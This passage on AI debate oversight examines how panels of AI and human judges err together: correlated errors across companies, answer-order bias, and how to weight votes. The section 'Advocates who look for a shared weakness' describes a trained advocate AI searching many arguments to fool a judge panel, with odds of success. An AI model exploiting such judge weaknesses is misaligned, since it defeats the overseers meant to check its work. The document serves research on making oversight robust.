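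Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical among human forecasters. These are correlations between errors in probabilities, so an overseer can't put them directly into a formula for votes, but they suggest that models from three companies can provide much less information than three independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. Replacing judges with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes each makes but leave the remaining mistakes more alike.

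Judges with very different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly half expected if their errors were independent. The researchers defined an error as a disagreement with human raters, so some of the overlap may come from rating conventions that nobody explained to the judges.

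### Advocates who look for a shared weakness

These experiments measure how judges err on ordinary material, but a trained advocate has a reason to look for whatever fools the panel. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that a diverse jury could limit judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, they also predicted that adding judges with the same biases would not help.

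Suppose a panel decides by majority, and each judge would wrongly accept one in ten of the misleading arguments an advocate might make. If all the judges have the same weakness, one argument in ten fools the whole panel, however large it is. If their weaknesses are unrelated, 2.8% of the arguments fool a majority of a three-judge panel, and only 0.27% fool a majority of a seven-judge panel.

But an advocate in training tries many arguments. If it tries 100 unrelated ones, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one that beats the panel of three, and a 24% chance against the panel of seven. After 1,000 attempts, its chance against the panel of seven is 93%. Diversity makes a winning trick harder to find but doesn't rule it out. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want protocols that hold up against the worst claims an advocate can reach. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued assigned statements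 and weren't trained against the panel, so their results can't show whether such a search would find an argument that beats a diverse jury.

An overseer may be able to create some diversity with a single model by varying what each copy sees. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends Irving and colleagues' experiment with an image classifier as judge, and compares debate with a simpler procedure. That procedure shows the same judge several random parts of the image and combines its answers. When the judge had no further training, debate barely beat it. In the release example, the overseer could give each judge a different random sample of the test logs as well as the debate. It would then be harder for an advocate to mislead every judge with one argument, and the judges would have different evidence to share with each other.

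### Choosing how the panel decides

The overseer should collect each judge's verdict and reasons before the judges see one another's. She can let them talk afterwards, and she will have a record of who changed sides. If a dissenting judge switches after reading a log that the others pointed out, the overseer has learned something about the system. She should keep the judge's original vote if the judge switches without citing anything new. She should also have someone check a lone dissenter's reason, since that judge may have noticed a flaw the others missed.

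Discussion is riskier with AI judges. It helped Carro and colleagues' mixed panels, but Laddha and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in every panel they tried. Their best discussion panel, three copies of one model, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model alone. Their best panel of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. They suggest that judges have little to exchange when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct, and that a confident wrong verdict can lead a correct judge to change its answer. Their models were also much smaller than those in Carro and colleagues' mixed panels, which may be why combining different models didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

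Weighting votes by confidence is more promising for people than for AI models. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the people in that analysis. The AI judges' confidence depended more on the belief in their instructions than on whether they were right. Those told to hold a wrong belief were usually less confident when they answered correctly, so weighting their votes by confidence would favour the wrong answer.

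Past accuracy is a safer guide, if the overseer has enough cases with known answers. For independent judges who are equally accurate whichever side is right, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 75% of the time, all independently. Their weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 1.10, so the two weaker judges can together outvote the stronger one, and the panel is right 86% of the time. If the other two are right only 60% of the time, their weights are 0.41 each and they can't outvote the first judge. With a simple majority vote, this second panel would be right 74% of the time, less often than the first judge alone. It is therefore worth accepting somewhat less accurate judges to get variety, but only up to a point.

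The overseer can easily get some variety by changing the order of the arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a small Llama model with no assigned belief was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Small Qwen and Gemma models also favoured whichever side came first. A panel of all three, reading the debate in the same order, would share this bias despite having three different developers. If she shows each model both orders, a verdict that depends on the order will appear as a disagreement. Stronger judges need this check too, since the newest MiniMax model that Yang and colleagues tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers.

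A panel of people and AI judges may be more varied than a panel of different AI models. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which crowds that combined people and language models outperformed people alone and language models alone. Carro and colleagues found no clear benefit from discussions between people and models, but they didn't test having one person and several different models vote independently.

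Before adding a second judge, the overseer can measure how much that judge would help. She gives both judges the same 100 debates with known answers and counts the ones both get wrong. If each is wrong on 30 and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about nine. If they are both wrong on 25, the correlation between their errors is (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.76, and the second judge will rarely catch the first one's mistakes. She would do better to look for a judge who is right on some of those 25, even one who makes a few more errors elsewhere.
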